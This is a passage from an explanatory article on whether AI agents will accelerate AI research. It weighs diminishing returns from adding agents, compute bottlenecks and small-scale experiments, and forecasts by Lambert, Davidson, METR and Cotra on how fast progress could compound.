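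His second reason is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day, and Lambert expects AI models to have the same problem. The thousand agents working on Fermat's theorem found enough to do without a researcher steering them, but they started with precise statements to prove, which research on AI seldom provides. Lambert also expects people to keep deciding who gets computing power, since companies are unlikely to give agents billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from start to finish.

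Others expect agents to reorganise research around these limits. If experiments are slow, agents could test ideas on small models in hours, stop bad runs early and choose the remaining ones more carefully. With tests at a hundredth of the full size, they could try 100 ideas using the compute needed for one full-size test. The tool-call system that Yu's team built is a modest example of this approach, since it starts some tests sooner but doesn't make any of them faster.

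How well this would work depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones. Davidson (2026) mentions in *Updates from METR report* that much progress may come from algorithms that help only at large scale, which small experiments would miss. He thinks METR's result rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since more labour has already sped up progress without a matching increase in the growth of computing power. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow research later, and considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

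Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. People at Anthropic still do much of the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If agents begin to make such contributions and progress stays at about twice the old rate, Lambert's explanation will look stronger. If the rate keeps rising while the chip supply grows no faster than before, agents will probably have found ways around the slow experiments.
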